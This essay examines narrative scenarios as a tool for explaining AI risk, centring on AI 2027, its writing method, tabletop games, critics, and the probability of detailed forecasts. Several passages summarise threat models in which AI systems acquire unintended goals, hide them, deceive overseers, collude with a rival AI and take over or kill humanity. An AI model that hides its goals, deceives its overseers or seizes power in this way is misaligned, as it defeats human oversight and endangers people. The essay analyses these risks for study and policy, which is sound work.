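# Narrative scenarios as a way of explaining AI risk

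## What a narrative scenario is and what it is meant to do

A narrative scenario describes one possible future as a sequence of events. Each event should help cause the next, so that a reader can follow how the world gets from its present state to the final one. A scenario that gives the months or years of its events is a dated scenario, and anyone can later compare it with what happened.

The best-known example about artificial intelligence is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and then, in one of two endings, kill nearly everyone. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, Jasmine Sun (2025) sorts the reactions into arguments about the predictions and arguments about the scenario as a medium. The argument about the medium is more general.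 People can state their expectations of AI as probabilities, and it is not obvious what a story adds to a careful estimate apart from vividness.

### From nuclear war to AI

*An updated scenario typology*, a 2003 survey of the field by van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, put the history of scenario analysis at fifty years. Herman Kahn, an early practitioner, was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow, to make officials think past the first exchange. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team gave managers several contrasting stories about oil, including one in which the producing countries held back supply and prices jumped. The oil crisis of October 1973 made the exercise famous. This practice,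 now called scenario planning, means writing several contrasting futures to prepare an organisation for each, usually without saying how likely they are. The techniques have since multiplied, and *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) counted 23 variations in eight categories.

*AI 2027* grew out of a remote workshop held by AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast AI development. Participants had a limited time to write "vignettes", short stories about the future. Kokotajlo expanded his into *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post of August 2021 that moves forward year by year. Alexander (2025) describes what followed in *Introducing AI 2027*. The post had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later and the sequel did not appear while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a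 nonprofit, to produce it. By then the 2021 post had got enough right, despite its misses, that people were willing to listen to him. Five people worked on the sequel for more than half a year, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote their drafts in a livelier style.

### The story of AI 2027

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the AI agents of mid-2025 impress in demonstrations but bungle real tasks. OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American firm is ahead, builds the world's largest datacentres and trains a series of models, starting with Agent-1, mainly to speed up AI research. China gathers its chips under one company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and OpenBrain's staff can barely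 follow the work. Agent-4 has also acquired goals that differ from those OpenBrain specified, and it plans to build a successor loyal to Agent-4. The safety team finds circumstantial evidence, a whistleblower leaks its memo, and a joint committee of executives and officials must decide what to do while DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4's successor wins the government's trust and uses a public peace deal to hide a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. The two design a new AI, which kills almost all humans with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing to use Agent-4. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and grows rich, though a small committee controls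 the AIs.

The authors describe the scenario as their best guess and as one of many possible futures. They say they wrote it partly because very few people had tried to set out any plausible path through the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. Alexander hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or get people to say in detail why they disagreed.

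### Guessing, exploring, recommending

Some critics have called *AI 2027* science fiction. When Sun raised this with Kokotajlo, he replied that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he had tried to guess what would happen. He had seen both approaches at the AI Impacts workshop. Some participants, including him, wrote timelines that began in the present and attached dates to events. Others invented a character and described, for example, a day in 2035 on which she talks to her AI husband.

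This distinction depends on the author's intent, which a reader cannot see on the page. *AI 2027* includes a leaked memo and a newspaper headline, as a thriller might. An author who sincerely wants to predict may also have other motives. Sun reports the complaint that forecasts, including expert surveys, mix evidence with advocacy because the people who frame them have their own goals. *AI 2027* shows at least a trace of this. Its authors reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, but they added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome, which is not a reason to think that outcome likely. A reader can see whether a story gives dates and figures that could turn out to be wrong. Sun takes the authors' willingness to give them as a sign that they believe what they wrote, and it is some evidence of that, though hardly any evidence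 that they are good at forecasting.

Researchers who study scenarios had terms for these differences well before 2025. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, classify scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen (predictive), what can happen (exploratory), or how to reach a target (normative). Van Notten and colleagues also distinguish forecasting, which works forward from the present, from backcasting, which works back from a future end point. They add that hybrids are common in practice.

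Recent AI scenarios serve all of these purposes. *AI 2027* is meant to be predictive. Kokotajlo and colleagues name "predictive accuracy" as their goal and say that the scenario is not a recommendation. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, is exploratory. Its five scenarios run from a new "AI winter", a long stall in progress, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. CFG chose them for their diversity as well as their plausibility, so that policymakers can test a policy against each. *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026, is normative. The group introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it asks the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown. It is also a hybrid of the kind van Notten and colleagues had in mind, because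 it forecasts what the plan is supposed to prevent, which is superintelligence arriving in 2030 instead of 2040 if the two governments do not act decisively.

Whether a scenario has failed depends on its purpose. CFG's five futures are useful because of the contrast between them, even though at most one can come true. A planner can learn a lot from an improbable future if it reveals a weak policy. *AI 2027* offers much less contrast because its two endings share a single history up to October 2027. Kokotajlo told Sun that he had hoped for a branching set of scenarios written by many people. His group offered prizes for them, but only about 15 people entered and most of the entries were poor.

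Many scenario writers would reject the aim of prediction. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, say that scenario-writing aims for plausibility and deliberately avoids prediction, which it treats as impossible. They collected stories from 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers, who each had to imagine in about 300 words how generative AI might harm the news environment five years ahead. The researchers told respondents that a good scenario is creative, specific, believable and plausible, and promised a bonus for the best tenth by those standards. Accuracy could not be a criterion, because judging it would have delayed the bonus by five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues also call their own task impossible, and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war, but they think the attempt is worthwhile, partly because it lets others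 check years later who was right. Authors who aim to predict therefore have to explain a missed date, which those who write scenarios for planning can ignore.

### Stories and probability distributions

A probability distribution gives the likelihood of each possible value of a quantity. A forecaster estimating when AI will surpass the best human programmers might put 10 per cent on 2027, 12 per cent on 2028 and so on through later years, with the remainder on "never", so that the total is 100 per cent. A reader can work out the chance that the milestone comes before 2030 by adding the figures for the earlier years. The figures do not show which company gets there first, whether anyone outside the company knows, or what the government does in the following month.

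A scenario supplies those things only because its author picks a single value for each. In *AI 2027* the vice president wins the 2028 American election. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team was not at all confident that J. D. Vance would even run. They had asked people who work on policy in Washington, none of whom knew, and went with their best guess. The scenario also specifies the type of contract through which the Pentagon hires OpenBrain, and Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in a marginal note that they chose one to be concrete. A reader who skips the notes cannot tell these details from the ones the authors would defend.

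The same problem arises on a larger scale. According to an appendix to AI 2027, the story is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then it could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the AIs in the story accelerate research, and the appendix estimates that the central developments of that year could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. The story points to this appendix at the right place, but it describes January 2027 in the same assured present tense as the month before.

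A story and a probability distribution over dates are compatible, and these authors had both. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive (their mode), but their medians, the years by which they thought its arrival was as likely as not, were somewhat later. Neither the story nor the distribution can be derived from the other.

### Threat models without dates

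Much of what a scenario conveys about risk does not depend on its dates. A threat model is a specific account of how harm would come about: who or what causes it, by which steps, and what would stop it. *AI 2027* gives one across its two endings, and none of its steps depends on the year. In the race ending, a company relies on AI to do its AI research until people can no longer check the work. Training rewards appearing honest as well as being honest, so the system ends up with goals its makers did not intend, and it passes those goals to its successor. Competition makes stopping look like too great a loss. The slowdown ending adds what would stop the harm, which is a pause and a return to models whose reasoning people can read.

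Other writers have described AI catastrophe without giving dates. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) has two parts. In one, society uses machine learning to pursue whatever it can measure, such as reported satisfaction or profit, and gradually loses the ability to steer toward what it cares about. In the other, training produces influence-seeking systems that behave well until some shock lets them stop. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a catastrophe without a single dominant AI, in which companies automate their own management and trade increasingly with one another until their combined activity uses up resources that humans need to live.

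An account without dates spares its author the embarrassment of a missed prediction, but the passage of time alone will never test it. A dated account can get its timetable wrong while its threat model remains as strong or as weak as before, so a reader who dismisses the danger because a model came out a year late has confused the timetable with the threat model. Specific details can lead to a similar mistake. Someone who hears that China steals the weights in February 2027 may answer that OpenBrain could have guarded them better. This is a fair objection to that episode, but it weakens the threat model much less, because the theft only adds to a competitive pressure that could have other sources.

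### Three separate questions

People who defend scenarios tend to credit them with several benefits at once. *Imagination*, a chapter in a foresight textbook, lists among their uses making abstract accounts more concrete and structuring discussion so that hidden assumptions come into the open. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that describing the whole picture made them notice questions they had missed, and that they hope to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures. These claims raise three questions that call for different evidence: whether writing a scenario improves the author's thinking, whether reading it makes beliefs more accurate, and whether it leads people to act.

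A scenario can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. While he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that he never made public. He told Sun that it taught him something about how companies behave once they fall behind, but it cannot have changed what the public believed. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, used a computer model called World3 to project population and resource use. Goeminne and Mutombo argue in *The field of scenarios* that the model showed where the world was heading if nothing fundamental changed, and that readers distrusted the report largely because they misunderstood what such information was for. They think its main effect was to start a debate about population and resources. If they are right, the report prompted debate even though it left some readers with a mistaken idea of its purpose. *AI 2040* may not lead to action, but Kokotajlo told Axios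 that it is still worth recommending what would be good even if the audience will probably not listen.

Accuracy is the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers can ask authors what they learned and look for traces of a scenario in speeches or policies. They can also measure whether readers become more worried, but that worry may not be justified. For example, a story might raise a reader's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 20 per cent. This makes the estimate more accurate if the evidence supports a figure near 20, but less accurate if it supports one near 5. Forecasters disagree about the right figure, so a change in readers' concern cannot by itself show whether the story informed them.

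## What authors learn by writing a scenario

Kokotajlo and his co-authors believe that writing *AI 2027* taught them things that estimating dates would not have. The evidence for this is mainly their own account, but they have described their method in unusual detail, so outsiders can at least see where the learning might have come from.

### How the group wrote AI 2027

Work on *AI 2027* began more than a year before publication. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland recalls writing a first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time, mainly on forecasts of computing power and security.

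Kokotajlo and colleagues first settled what happens up to mid-2025, then took that as given and wrote the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. Working forward prevents an author from choosing a favourite catastrophe first and then looking for a route to it. Starting again is useful because a problem that appears in 2027 may have its cause in 2025. They also corrected drafts that real events had contradicted. In an early version, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law. In reality it did not, and Kokotajlo told Sun that the published story has basically no meaningful regulation of AI.

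When the story reached 2027, the authors paused to run tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies or AI systems and see what follows from their decisions. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It opens in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

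Kokotajlo and colleagues say they drew on about 25 games for the scenario, though the About page gives the number only as "more than a dozen". The team considered publishing the events of one game as the scenario, but decided to write its own text and borrow from the games. This was sensible, since the outcome of a game depends on what a dozen people happen to try in an afternoon. Games that started from the same position in April 2027 led to very different worlds, so little of the later story follows from the earlier part.

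A game also has an advantage over writing alone, because an author who controls every character can let a rival do nothing to suit the plot, whereas a player representing China will look for a way to respond. Other researchers use games for similar reasons. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play presented by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, lets decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about AI.

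The largest round of review came at the end of December 2024, when more than 100 people commented on a draft. The reviewers did not all share the group's outlook, since those it thanks by name include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI. After publication the group offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast enough that it would have written a substantially different story. Scott Alexander's rewriting probably helped readers more than it helped the group learn about AI, because it changed the style and not the group's guesses.

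The authors found it hard to follow their rule of writing down their best guess. Lifland told AXRP that an author who always picks the most likely next event ends up with a future that is too normal. Suppose some shock has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. In each month it will most likely not happen, so the author leaves it out. If the months are independent, however, the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events, but each one would also have given critics an improbable event to criticise.

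In writing the story, the authors also had to make choices where they had no clear view. They had to give Agent-4 goals without knowing what goals an advanced AI would have. They listed several hypotheses, put the one they thought most likely into the story, and published the list as a separate forecast. Lifland recalls giving the chosen hypothesis perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. The list, which they made because the story needed one answer, was more useful than the answer.

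The method worked less well for the dates. When the project began, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could automate all human work was about 2027, and the story kept that date after his median had moved. Lifland says that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or halving the speed at which its AIs improve, would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes. The forecasts of computing power came early and were easy to adjust, but the timeline forecasts came late and, apart from helping to space out some milestones, mainly explained the authors' reasoning. An author can revise a probability distribution in minutes but must rebuild a story in which each event depends on the one before, so the story may lag behind the author's beliefs.

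### Asking what happens next

Kokotajlo recommends writing a year-by-year account to anyone who wants a better picture of the future. He told Sun that it helps because the writer has to ask at every step how people would react to what has just happened. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, he had to decide what chatbots would say once everyone was asking them about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to recite an approved line, and that users would then find them dull and demand more personality. Writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI led him to expect that companies a few months behind the leader would start calling for safety rules, because an unrestrained race would no longer benefit them as much.

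His favourite example comes from a tabletop exercise in which one group of players asked their AIs, which were mildly superhuman and thought at 50 times human speed, to design a polygraph that worked. The organisers decided that this was probably possible. Governments negotiating a treaty had seen no way to know whether the other side would comply, but now each could test the other's leaders every day by asking whether they knew of any violation. A country could cheat only by keeping its whole chain of command ignorant, which made the treaty credible. The president also used the polygraph at home to test officials for loyalty. Many of them failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

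The game led the team to think about lie detectors for the first time, but it gave them no evidence that the device is feasible, because the organisers simply ruled that it was. The team learned that if AI makes reliable lie detection possible, treaties become easier and struggles within governments more dangerous, and both could happen quickly. This is worth knowing even if such a device is unlikely. But the idea came from a player's unexpected request, which supports playing with other people at least as much as it supports writing.

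*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published while working on its next scenario, gives a second example. The group wanted the United States and China to agree in that scenario to pause AI development before either had a superhuman programmer. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not yet exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. They also changed their current policy priorities.

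An arms-control specialist could have told the writers that a treaty needs verification, but they found the deadline for it by putting dates in their story. If the pause must come before a certain milestone, and verification technology takes time to develop, governments have to start paying for the technology well before they are ready to sign anything. A list of recommendations can include both the treaty and the technology without anyone noticing that work on the technology must start years earlier. This lesson holds even if the story is improbable, because the steps would come in the same order in any future that contained such a treaty.

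### Testing policies with stories

The group has turned this kind of discovery into a test for policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and looks for the point where the story stops being plausible.

A writer may get stuck at once on a proposal that has no content. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, may have nothing in mind beyond a liking for democracy. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Past automation created new jobs, so governments might plan to retrain people whose work AI takes over. A writer has to name the jobs they move into and consider how long it will be before AI can do those too. Writing a scenario also exposes goals that nobody has thought through. The AI Futures Project quotes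 the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead over China in AGI. The goal to "win the race" leaves open whether it would sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a licence or simply enjoy a year of growth.

Several weaknesses concern incentives. The group suggests asking at every moment in a story whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A treaty may look stable only because the author forgot that both countries still have reasons to break it. One reader objected that governments often act on impulse or pride, and gave American tariffs as an example. The group partly addresses this objection in its notes, where it accepts that actors may fail to pursue their interests, for instance through ignorance or poor coordination, but asks the author to explain why.

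The group wrote these examples itself and admits that it simplified them. They illustrate the test but do not show how often it catches a mistake that an ordinary critic would miss. An economist can attack the retraining analogy without writing a story. The verification episode is better evidence because the test exposed a fault in a plan that its authors wanted to succeed.

The result of the test also depends on the choice of story. The group argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in the crisis of *AI 2027*, because a law passed in 2026 would not remove OpenBrain's dilemma over Agent-4. But it concedes that liability may matter a great deal to someone worried about criminals misusing AI, since courts could still make the company pay. A policy can therefore fail the test because it is weak or because the author chose a story in which it is irrelevant. For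 policies that address only part of a problem, the group also proposes finding a story in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that story is and how much one had to change the original to reach it.

The opposite error is to let a policy succeed because the author decided it would. The group does not treat a successful story as sufficient. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps the client reject unrealistic plans but is not enough to win the contract.

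*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar procedure. The researchers began with stories of about 340 words in which generative AI causes political manipulation, unemployment or media sensationalism in the United States. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as labelling AI-generated news. A language model rewrote each story as if a set of these remedies were in force. A model that imitated public ratings then scored the old and new versions for the severity of the harm and the number of people affected. The researchers considered the improvement alongside experts' estimates of cost and the remedies' popularity. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone allow just over two billion combinations, so the researchers used a search algorithm to look for good ones.

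Barnett and colleagues stress that they measure perceived, not actual, harm reduction, and suggest using the results only to decide which policies deserve a proper evaluation. They discarded any set of remedies whose story scored below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, which happened less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Their caution about the results also applies to stories written by people, because a short story can easily skip the steps at which a policy would fail. For scenario scrutiny to rule out any policy, the author has to write out those steps and other people have to challenge them.

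*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's most ambitious attempt to do this. The group spent most of its time on it for about a year before publishing it on 9 July 2026. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander calls it a wish list, though the group considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. A recommendation need not be as probable as a forecast, because people may reasonably aim for an outcome they do not expect, but it still has to show that each actor could take its next step.

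Readers can use this detail to question a scenario. In a comment under the announcement, Csaba Tóth praised the scenario for setting out the chain of events but questioned its politics. He thought it assumed that by 2028 American leaders would see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, as AI safety researchers do. He also asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, although it has legal powers to do so and voters might welcome it. Here he was applying the group's question about incentives to its own plan, which he could do because the group had written down what the government does in each period.

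*Plan A* also casts doubt on a lesson from writing *AI 2027*. While working on the earlier scenario, the group tried to write a hopeful ending in which humanity slows down for much longer than two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that they could not make one realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were too demanding, and that they found this instructive. They settled for an ending in which humanity gets lucky. A year later, the same group published *Plan A*, in which the delay lasts ten years. The two results are compatible, because *Plan A* describes what governments ought to attempt rather than what would probably happen. Even so, an author's failure to write a convincing story may reflect how long the author tried as well as how the world works.

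### What the method costs

According to the AI Futures Project, readers of a scenario can get stuck on specifics that the argument does not need, and flagging the uncertain ones by writing that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" would be awkward. The group adds that a story takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. It recommends notes and expandable boxes for the uncertain details, and a separate list of the main ideas for people who only skim.

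Authors may also grow more confident in a scenario after writing it while remaining confused about the parts it glosses over. The group thinks abstract argument leaves even more confusion, and it relies on outside reviewers to find what remains. It regards anchoring on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk. An author's best guess can dominate their thinking even when it is improbable, partly because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it (the simulation heuristic). The group therefore advises authors to favour policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

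### Experiments on scenario planning

Researchers can test whether working with scenarios makes people overconfident. The closest evidence comes from scenario planning, though its users usually work with several futures instead of one.

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on confidence ranges and two on whether people's beliefs are coherent. A confidence range is the interval within which someone expects a figure to fall, and people tend to make it too narrow. The participants, MBA students, made forecasts about strategic issues they chose themselves, such as a firm's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). But there was no control group, so the students may have widened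 their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer. A wider range is also an improvement only if the original one was too narrow.

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios help by offsetting one bias with another. A detailed story makes an unusual future seem likelier than it should, which counters people's overconfidence in the future they already expect. If so, the benefit comes from having several stories that describe different futures. An author who spends a year on a single story may come to overestimate how likely it is, with no other stories to correct this.

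Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite effect in a 1996 experiment described by Phadnis and colleagues. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. The difference from Schoemaker's result may come from the control group or from his students' greater knowledge of their subjects.

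In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that 252 graduate management students showed less framing bias after scenario planning. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, for example as gains or as losses. Scenario planning also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated this quality themselves. People may enjoy a method and rate their decisions highly without deciding any better.

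Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops on American freight transport, in which experienced executives, officials and other specialists judged real proposals for roads, ports and railways over a 30-year horizon. Participants answered a questionnaire beforehand, spent the morning on one scenario written by the researchers, and heard about the others after lunch. By the end of the day, they had changed 55 per cent of their individual judgements in the first workshop and 69 per cent in the second, but their overall confidence had not changed. In the second workshop, average confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty).

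A morning spent discussing one scenario seems to have anchored the experts' advice, which shifted to suit that future. The organisers had assigned the experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, and nothing in the workshop made one scenario likelier than another. In the second workshop, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about investments that were useful in the expert's scenario became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely as the rest to change their minds. The participants' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so some of the agreement between advice and scenario may come from people staying consistent with what they had just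 said.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, building specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent after they considered several scenarios. Advocates of scenario planning would hope for this result, but a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The workshops had no control group because the agencies wanted usable advice from everyone present. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a related benefit in a business simulation game, where players who analysed multiple scenarios found it easier to abandon a strategy that had stopped working.

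None of this shows that scenarios make forecasts more accurate. Schoemaker measured confidence ranges and coherence, Meissner and Wulf measured framing and decision quality, and Phadnis and colleagues measured advice, confidence and preferences. An experiment ends long before anyone can score a thirty-year forecast about freight.

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) showed 68 business students graphs of invented weekly demand for six products. Demand fluctuated at random around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the graphs missed it by 16.9 units on average. Those who also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario missed by 23 to 24 units, and were just as overconfident. They appear to have relied on whichever scenario matched the latest movement in the graph, and so mistaken random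 variation for a trend.

Scenarios had little chance of helping in this study because the next week's demand did not depend on anything in them, whereas a scenario about AI may contain real information about causes. The students also read short, finished scenarios, while Kokotajlo's claim is about people who write their own and have others criticize them. To test that claim, researchers could randomly assign forecasters either to write a dated scenario or to spend the same amount of time on ordinary analysis, then score both groups' forecasts when the dates arrive.

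## How probable one detailed story can be

Forecasters may wait years to learn whether a scenario's dates were right, but they can estimate an upper limit on its probability as soon as it is published. A scenario comes true only if all of its many events happen, so it can't be more probable than the least likely of them.

### Multiplying the steps

A detailed scenario is a conjunction, a claim that several events will all happen, so it can never be more probable than any one of those events. Its probability is the probability of the first event, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given those before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the total is about 35 per cent. A reader could therefore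 find every step convincing and still be right to think that the whole story probably won't happen. People often judge a detailed account to be more probable than a simpler claim it contains, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

The words "given those before it" matter because steps that share a cause tend to happen together. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a story has five steps that each have a 90 per cent chance in the fast case and a 10 per cent chance in the slow one. Taken alone, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying those five figures gives 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The correct total is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30 per cent. Once the first step has happened, progress is probably fast, which raises the chance of the second step to 82 per cent and the chance of each later one to about 90 per cent.

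One event can also make another less likely. If companies guard their models more closely as the models improve, a better model is less likely to be stolen, and multiplying separate guesses for the two events overstates the chance of both. But in a story whose events are supposed to cause one another, most links between events should raise the probability of the whole story.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model built after *AI 2027*, contains a link of this kind. In 17 per cent of the futures it simulates, AI that has taken over AI research speeds up its own improvement at least as sharply as the group had assumed for *AI 2027*. The share rises to 35 per cent among futures in which AI can do all of a leading company's programming by 2027. Lifland explained to AXRP that if AI automates programming soon, it will have needed relatively little computing power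 and few new ideas to get there, and it will probably need less of both for the next stage. Multiplying the chance of an early start by 17 per cent would therefore give only about half the correct probability of both happening. Kokotajlo is less sure of the link, because a later start would leave AI with far more accumulated computing power to use.

### The most likely year

Choosing a date for a story is a separate difficulty, because the single most likely year for an event may be well before the year by which it will probably have happened. Waiting times are usually lopsided, since an event cannot happen before today but may take decades.

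Suppose an invented forecast gives the waiting time a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 4 years, and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 0.6. About two-thirds of the probability then lies between 2.2 and 7.3 years. The mode, where the curve peaks, is 4 × e^(−0.36), or 2.8 years. The mean is 4 × e^(0.18), or 4.8 years, because a few very long waits pull up the average. The chance that the wait ends within 2.75 years is about 27 per cent.

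Those 2.75 years run from the start of April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, to the end of 2027. On this forecast, the most likely moment is the turn of 2028, the median is spring 2029 and the mean is the beginning of 2030. One person can believe all three without contradiction. No twelve-month period has more than about a 20 per cent chance, so even a writer who picks the most likely year will probably be wrong.

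Kokotajlo's real forecast had the same lopsided shape. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, and Lifland's median was 2031. The story kept the 2027 date because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year, and because the group wanted to avoid rewriting it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a 20 per cent chance of events moving at least that quickly. A mode can easily fall that early. In a lognormal distribution, 27 per cent of the probability comes before the peak when σ is 0.6, and 20 per cent when σ is 0.84.

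Confusing these figures can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they have not. When the group published new forecasts in late 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians. With the invented forecast above, the same mistake would suggest a delay of more than a year, even though no number had changed. The AI Futures Project called the newspapers' comparison wrong but accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode.

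The median lengths of a story's stages also do not necessarily add up to the median length of the whole story, which is a problem for anyone writing one stage at a time. Suppose a story has two independent stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking five. Each stage has a median of one year, so using the medians gives a two-year story. But both stages are short only 36 per cent of the time. Otherwise the total is six or ten years, and the median total is six. Lifland told AXRP that his own median forecasts for automated programming and for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything are three years apart, yet his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years. A story built entirely from typical stages will therefore tend to run too fast, just as one built only from the most likely next events will have too few surprises.

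### What a graph of dates leaves out

A probability distribution over dates avoids these problems, but it doesn't describe how anything happens. Forecasters in two very different worlds could give AI the same 10 per cent chance of surpassing the best humans at every mental task by the end of 2027, 50 per cent by 2032 and 90 per cent by 2050. In one world, training gives the AI goals that its makers did not intend, and it hides them and uses its control of a company's research to pass them on to its successors. In the other, the AI does exactly what its owners ask, and a dozen executives and officials use it to ensure that nobody can remove them from power.

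Both worlds have the same graph, but they need different precautions. Testing an AI for hidden goals could save the first world. In the second, the AI would pass every such test, and people would need laws about who may give it orders. The endings of *AI 2027* differ in nearly the same way. Alexander's summary in *Introducing AI 2027* uses one set of dates for both. If the AI has the wrong goals, it may move against humans as early as 2030, and if it has the right ones, power falls by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the American executive branch.

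Separate distributions also do not show which events go together. A forecaster might give a 50 per cent chance that AI automates its own research by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States and China sign a treaty by then. Those figures fit a world in which the treaty happens only if AI automates research, and also one in which it happens only if AI does not. Governments would have the treaty when they needed it only in the first case. Forecasters could give a probability to every combination of events, but ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations, which is more than anyone would write down.

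A scenario describes one of those combinations. The reader learns how its events fit together, but not whether its probability is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent, or which of the other 1,023 combinations deserve more attention.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, objects strongly to this lack of weights. He approves of AI 2027's aim of getting people to act on AI risk, but calls it a work of fiction with no serious analysis of alternatives, and thinks it persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting.

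He gives two examples. Agent-2 never stops learning, which would solve an old and difficult research problem, but the story explains this only by describing datacentres that produce training data day and night. Marcus replies that synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but that nobody knows how to produce it for questions such as how a 30 per cent tariff would affect the world economy. Agent-3 depends on breakthroughs in memory and in machine thought that does not use words. Marcus notes that the story moves to the president's briefing instead of explaining how these breakthroughs came about, and describes politicians' belief in Agent-3 rather than how it works.

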